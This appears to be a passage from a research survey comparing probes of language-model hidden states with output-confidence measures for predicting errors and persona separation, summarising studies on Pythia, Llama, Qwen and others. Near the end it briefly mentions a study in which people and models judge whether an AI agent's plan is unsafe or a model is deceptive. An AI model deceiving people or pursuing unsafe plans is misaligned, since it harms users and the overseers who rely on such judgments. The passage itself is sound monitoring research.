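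So someone who sees only outputs may not be able to compare two other personas using a measure that was checked against the Assistant. Entropy alone is misleading in another way. The model predicted famous texts, such as passages of Shakespeare, with very low entropy, but it almost never claimed to have written them.

### Entropy and truth during training

Entropy can also reflect a different separation, between truthful and untruthful sources. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. In a collection of news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects an unreliable source can lower its confidence in the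 usual answer to the next question.

They tested this on 15 versions of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training. Each prompt contained four factual statements, with those before the last one either all true or all false. The researchers measured how much higher the entropy of the last prediction was after false statements than after true ones. They also trained a labelled probe to tell from the hidden states which kind of context had come before. These are some of the results:

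| Training step | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC | Last word predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.383 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.467 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.219 | 0.587 | 24.2% |
| 20,000 | 0.355 | 0.754 | 65.5% |
| 60,000 | 0.421 | 0.802 | 77.2% |
| 120,000 | 0.536 | 0.835 | 84.2% |
| 130,000 | 0.565 | 0.783 | 85.8% |
| 143,000 | 0.518 | 0.831 | 87.5% |

The entropy gap and the probe's AUROC have a correlation of about 0.96 across all 15 versions. This doesn't establish that the entropy gap is a good stand-in for hidden separation. Almost everything about a model improves during training, including its knowledge of the facts, so any two of these measures would correlate. Over the last seven versions, where the general improvement had slowed, the correlation is only about 0.13. Seven points are too few to show that the link has disappeared, but they show that the 0.96 depends mostly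 on the early stages. The probe's scores are also noisy, since an untrained model should give an AUROC of 0.5 but gave 0.383.

A second experiment, with Llama-3-8B, gives better evidence for a causal link. The correct answer to a question was about 4.6 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of the difference between the average "true" and "false" states to the hidden states at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. The direction that separates the two contexts therefore has some influence on the output, unlike the invisible direction in case A.

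Ravfogel and colleagues built a one-layer model to study the mechanism, and in it they could trace exactly how output entropy and linear separability are linked. Parts of the hidden state cancelled in true contexts but not in false ones, so hidden states in false contexts were longer. The rescaling step therefore shrank their useful entries more, which flattened the output probabilities and raised their entropy. This step also made the true and false contexts linearly separable. In Pythia-6.9B, they found no evidence that rescaling creates this separation, and the truth signal built up gradually over many layers.

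### A direct test of logit variance

There appears to be no published study that tests whether the variance of a logit margin across personas predicts how well hidden states separate by persona. Liu and Chu split the variance of logits but used templates, Costa and Vicente used ratings and counted dimensions, and G. used entropy and likelihood. The test would need the following steps:

1. Choose about 50 personas and a few hundred yes-or-no questions. Have every persona answer every question, using several wordings of both the question and the persona instruction.
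2. At the token just before the answer, store the hidden state at every layer and the log probabilities of the whole vocabulary.
3. For each pair of personas, calculate the total variance of the margin, its separation index d′_margin, and how much the difference between the personas varies from question to question. Repeat this with other answer pairs, such as "True" and "False", because each pair reads a different direction.
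4. Measure hidden separation at each layer with d′ and with a probe, using separate questions for fitting and testing.
5. Check how well each output measure ranks the pairs of personas by their hidden separation, and compare the results with those for shuffled persona tags.

Fifty personas give 1,225 pairs, but these aren't independent, since each persona appears in 49 of them. Any significance test should therefore shuffle whole personas. The comparison should also be made within one model at a time, because the length of u affects the variance.

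At the final layer, d′_margin can't exceed the full d′, and enough log probabilities must reproduce the full d′. Nobody knows how many tokens' log probabilities it takes to recover most of the full d′, or how much of the separation in the middle layers shows up in the outputs at all. *What do your logits know?* (2026) suggests a suitable scale for the first question by comparing the generated answer, the two highest logits, progressively larger sets of logits and the full hidden state.

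The experiment should include both questions of opinion and simple factual questions, because the choice could decide the outcome. Personas will disagree on questions of opinion, so even a crude variance may reveal the separation. On simple facts that every persona answers correctly, the margins may hardly differ while the hidden states still separate by persona.

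## What hidden states add to output confidence in predicting errors

Outputs and hidden states are easier to compare as predictors of errors than as measures of persona separation. An answer key shows which answers are wrong, so researchers can compute each measure's AUROC to see how well it ranks wrong answers as more suspect than right ones.

The comparison is not quite even, because most output measures need no labels, while nearly all the probes in this section were trained on labelled examples. If such a probe beats an output measure, the hidden states contain information about errors that the output measure lacks, but a search without labels might not find it.

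### Four measures of output confidence

The simplest measure is the top-token probability, which is the probability that the model gives to its most likely next token. Token entropy also takes account of the other tokens:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Suppose that the most likely token has a probability of 0.5. If a single rival has the other half, the entropy is 0.69. If 50 rivals share it equally, the entropy is 2.65, although the top-token probability is the same.

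Most answers contain several tokens, so researchers have to combine each token's confidence values. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tried six measures for whole answers, including the highest entropy at any token, the average entropy, the lowest top-token probability and the average gap between the two most likely tokens.

Token entropy mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may assign nearly all its probability to one answer but split it between two wordings, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Semantic entropy avoids this problem. The researcher samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy across the groups. If eight of ten answers name Canberra and two name Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats, whatever their wording.

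To measure P(True), a researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability the model assigns to "True". If "True" and "False" are the only likely replies, P(True) equals σ(m), where m is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False".

### Reading confidence from inside

A probe that predicts a model's errors from its hidden states may only be detecting the model's confidence, which the outputs already show. Low-confidence answers are wrong more often, and the hidden states that lead to them differ from those that lead to confident answers, so a probe can do well by distinguishing the two.

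Partial correlation can test for this. It measures how closely two quantities are related after accounting for a third. Let r_pe be the correlation between a probe's scores and errors, r_ue the correlation between the model's uncertainty and errors, and r_pu the correlation between the probe's scores and the uncertainty. The partial correlation between the probe's scores and errors is

(r_pe − r_pu·r_ue) / √[(1 − r_pu²)(1 − r_ue²)].

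Suppose that r_pe is 0.48 and r_ue is 0.6. The result then depends on how closely the probe follows the model's uncertainty:

| Correlation between probe and uncertainty | Partial correlation between probe and errors |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.60 |

In the top row, the probe adds nothing to the model's uncertainty as a predictor of errors. We would miss this if we checked only the probe's own correlation with errors, which is equally strong in all three rows.

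In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) applied this test to language models reading Wikipedia text. The target was the model's loss on each token, which is minus the natural log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Loss is a broader target than wrong answers, because some words are hard for anyone to predict. Carmichael used rank correlations and controlled for the top-token probability and the length of the hidden state.

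With these controls, the correlation between the probe's scores and the loss in GPT-2 fell from 0.514 to 0.289. This 43.8% reduction was the smallest among the 14 models. The largest was 75.8% and the average was 60.3%, so these probes mostly detected confidence.

The outputs also accounted for part of the remainder. Adding entropy to the controls reduced GPT-2's figure to 0.211. Carmichael then trained a small network to predict the loss from the final hidden state. Adding its predictions to the original controls instead left 0.140. The middle layer evidently held some information about the loss that this network couldn't recover from the final layer.

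In some models, almost nothing remained after controlling for confidence:

| Model | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 |

Carmichael attributes the differences mainly to architecture. All three Pythia runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, while the other six Pythia models scored between 0.21 and 0.38. But Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored differently despite having the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden state size, so training must matter too. Pythia 1.4B reached 0.314 early in training and then lost most of this signal, even as it became better at predicting text.

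Carmichael also measured how many errors a probe catches that output confidence misses. Three chat models answered questions about reading passages, medicine and common misconceptions. For each model, a probe trained only on Wikipedia text flagged the 20% of cases it scored as most suspicious, and a monitor based on output confidence flagged its own 20%. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, 10.9% to 13.4% of the errors were caught by the probe but missed by the confidence monitor. Carmichael describes these as confident errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

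This may be no better than flagging cases at random. Flagging 20% of cases at random would catch about 20% of the errors that confidence had missed, so if confidence catches 35% of all errors, random flags would catch another 13%. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, Carmichael calculated that random flags would catch 13.0% of the errors. The probe caught 14.9%. The question-answering tests had no such baseline.

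### When probes win and when they tie

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared probes with output measures on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions. They gave the models both correct and incorrect answers to each question, and trained a probe with labels to tell them apart from the hidden state at the last token. They also tested CCS. These are the AUROCs:

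| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The labelled probes did far better than any output measure. CCS, the more relevant comparison for someone without labels, clearly beat the output measures on the two larger models but was no better than semantic entropy on the two small ones. Wen and colleagues, and Farquhar and colleagues, got less encouraging results with CCS on this dataset.

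The gap nearly disappeared on ordinary questions. Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B on SciQ (science questions), CSQA (common-sense questions) and FEVER (factual claims to verify). P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95, while a simple method based on the average hidden states of labelled right and wrong answers scored 0.91 to 0.97.

Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how confident the model is when it is wrong. Output confidence can reveal an error only if the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This is often true of ordinary questions, where many errors come from gaps in the model's knowledge. But a model that has learned a popular myth may be as confident in it as in a fact. If right and wrong answers get equal confidence, an output measure has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe has the most to add in such cases, because hidden states can still differ between right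 and wrong answers.

The probe may be detecting something other than truth in such cases, though. A probe trained on TruthfulQA could learn to recognise popular myths, which would be of little use on other questions. When Cho and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA probes to SciQ, CSQA and FEVER, the average AUROC for each model was between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets and testing on another raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models trained to follow instructions, but barely helped GPT-2.

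The probes therefore need labels from a suitable range of questions, but they may not need many labels. With only 25 labelled answers from TruthfulQA, the method based on averages reached an AUROC of 0.69 on GPT-2, about 90% of its score with the full set of labels.

The TruthfulQA test may also exaggerate the gap, because the models judged answers that the researchers supplied. Semantic entropy normally describes the answers a model itself would give, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question would have the same entropy. The method could therefore score close to 0.5 on this test and still predict the model's own mistakes well. P(True) doesn't have this problem, because it concerns the supplied answer. It scored 0.64 for Qwen2-7B in one comparison and 0.48 in another, both far below the probe's score.

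A model's hidden states can also be informative about one kind of error and uninformative about another. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the lowest scores in Carmichael's tests, yet a labelled probe on the same model reached 0.92 on TruthfulQA. Carmichael's probes, trained on losses from Wikipedia text, scored only 0.499 to 0.568 on the fluent falsehoods in TruthfulQA. The hidden states may contain signs of a confident error that a probe trained on something else can miss.

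### Predicting a model's own failures

If this explanation is right, a probe should add little where the model's output confidence already reflects its risk of failure. Two studies of models working on physics problems and code are consistent with this.

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested whether irrelevant details disturb a model. They wrote 155 physics problems, each with four versions that differed in such a detail. One problem was to find the kinetic energy of an object, and it mentioned the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer for all four floor areas, but its probability for that answer was about 2.8 times lower with the largest area than with the smallest.

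The researchers called a family "sensitive" if changing the detail lowered the log probability of the right answer by at least 0.5. They trained a probe to predict sensitivity from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. On 135 families, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier that used token entropy. The difference was +0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141, so it is unclear which is better.

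Adding hidden states to a combination of nine simpler measures raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for this gain also just included zero. Mishra and colleagues reported the best of 28 layers, which gave the probe a small advantage. However, the target may have favoured entropy, because it was a change in the model's output probabilities rather than a wrong answer.

The probe would have looked much more impressive against weaker baselines. A classifier using only the words of the prompt scored 0.651, and one using the model's written reasoning scored 0.599. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend comparing probes with a fitted measure of output uncertainty, using the same examples for both.

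*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether a model's programs would pass their tests. It compared passing and failing attempts at the same problem, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising hard problems. For DiffuCoder, which writes code by repeatedly revising a partly blank text, a probe trained on labels scored 0.842, compared with 0.838 for token entropy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time, the probe scored 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the average log probability of the program's tokens.

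The DiffuCoder result comes from only 19 problems, and the researchers chose the layer using the same scores they reported, which favours the probe. Even with this advantage, the probe was not consistently better than output confidence. The hidden states did contain information about correctness, since the probe still scored 0.670 and 0.692 when the right and wrong programs differed only by a small change, such as replacing "<" with "<=". But most of this information seems to have been available in the outputs too.

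### Results that don't fit

Confident errors can't explain every case in which a probe predicts errors better than output confidence does. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model worked on logic puzzles, and a probe trained on labelled data predicted whether its eventual answer would be right from its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in those tokens.

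The likely reason is that the model often begins by restating the facts and rules of the puzzle, so confidence was often measuring its certainty about those words. That certainty is a poor predictor of whether its conclusion will be right.

The hidden states could also have reflected how hard the puzzle was, so Kirin repeated the test on 1,164 new questions and added six facts about each question to the comparison, such as the number of steps in the proof. Token confidence and these facts scored 0.681. Adding the hidden states raised the score to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with an interval from −0.006 to +0.109.

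Difficulty did not fully explain the probe's performance. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%. The probe used information that token confidence did not capture, but classifying the text would have worked about as well.

In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the result depended on the model. The researchers tested three models that answer questions about images, using VQA v2 (general questions) and TextVQA (questions about text in the image). These are the AUROCs for predicting whether an answer was right:

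| Model | VQA v2, output confidence | VQA v2, probe | TextVQA, output confidence | TextVQA, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.559 | 0.745 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.892 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.852 |

Output confidence beat the probe in three of the six comparisons. A probe can do worse even though the model computes its outputs from its hidden states, because the probe has to learn from a limited set of examples and uses only one layer, which may not contain everything that shapes the final answer.

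All three models were tested on the same datasets, so the type of question can't alone determine whether a probe helps. LLaVA's confidence predicted its errors poorly on both datasets, and the probe helped on both. PaliGemma's confidence predicted its errors well, and the probe did worse than confidence. These results and Kirin's fit a broader version of the explanation, that probes add the most where output confidence is uninformative, whether because the model is confidently wrong or for some other reason.

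This is partly true by definition, since a poor measure is easier to beat, and it doesn't guarantee that a probe will succeed when output confidence fails. Goel and colleagues gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps, replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number, and trained a probe to detect the replacement. The probe had an AUROC of about 0.98 or more in four models, one of which was tested both with and without extended reasoning. The best output measure scored between 0.57 and 0.69, because the models usually continued as fluently as before.

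The same probe could not predict whether the planted mistake would make the final answer wrong. The researchers took problems that the model solved without the mistake and checked whether it still reached the right answer when the mistake was planted. The probe's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53. The output measures also did badly, and some scored below 0.5.

The probe had learned to detect planted mistakes, not failures, so the hidden states may still contain information about the final answer. The test may also have had few failures caused by the planted mistakes. Without reasoning mode, the models solved only 23–31% of the problems before the researchers planted a mistake, and accuracy fell by just 4–8 percentage points afterwards. The experiment does show that a probe can detect an error in the text almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting how the model will respond to it.

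### Calibration and ranking

A confidence measure can also become better calibrated without getting better at finding errors. A measure is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, and 90% to answers that are right 60% of the time. Changing 99% to 80% and 90% to 60% calibrates the measure but leaves the order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

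Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, examined this difference in a practical setting. They collected answers from people and AI models to 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. For each question, they aimed to choose between the person's answer and the model's. Claude Sonnet alone scored 65.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either the person or Sonnet had given it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

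Claude Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, and Gemini's had an AUROC of 0.68. Rescaling the stated confidence improved its overall calibration, but did not necessarily make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and pairing of people with a model. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

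They also tried methods that use a model's internals, this time with Qwen3.5-9B. These included linear and non-linear probes of its hidden states and versions of the model they had trained to estimate its confidence. None consistently outperformed the better of the two sources alone. Finding the model's errors is not enough for this task, because the other answer also has to be right. When Claude Sonnet was wrong, groups of people working without AI help were right only 36.7% of the time.
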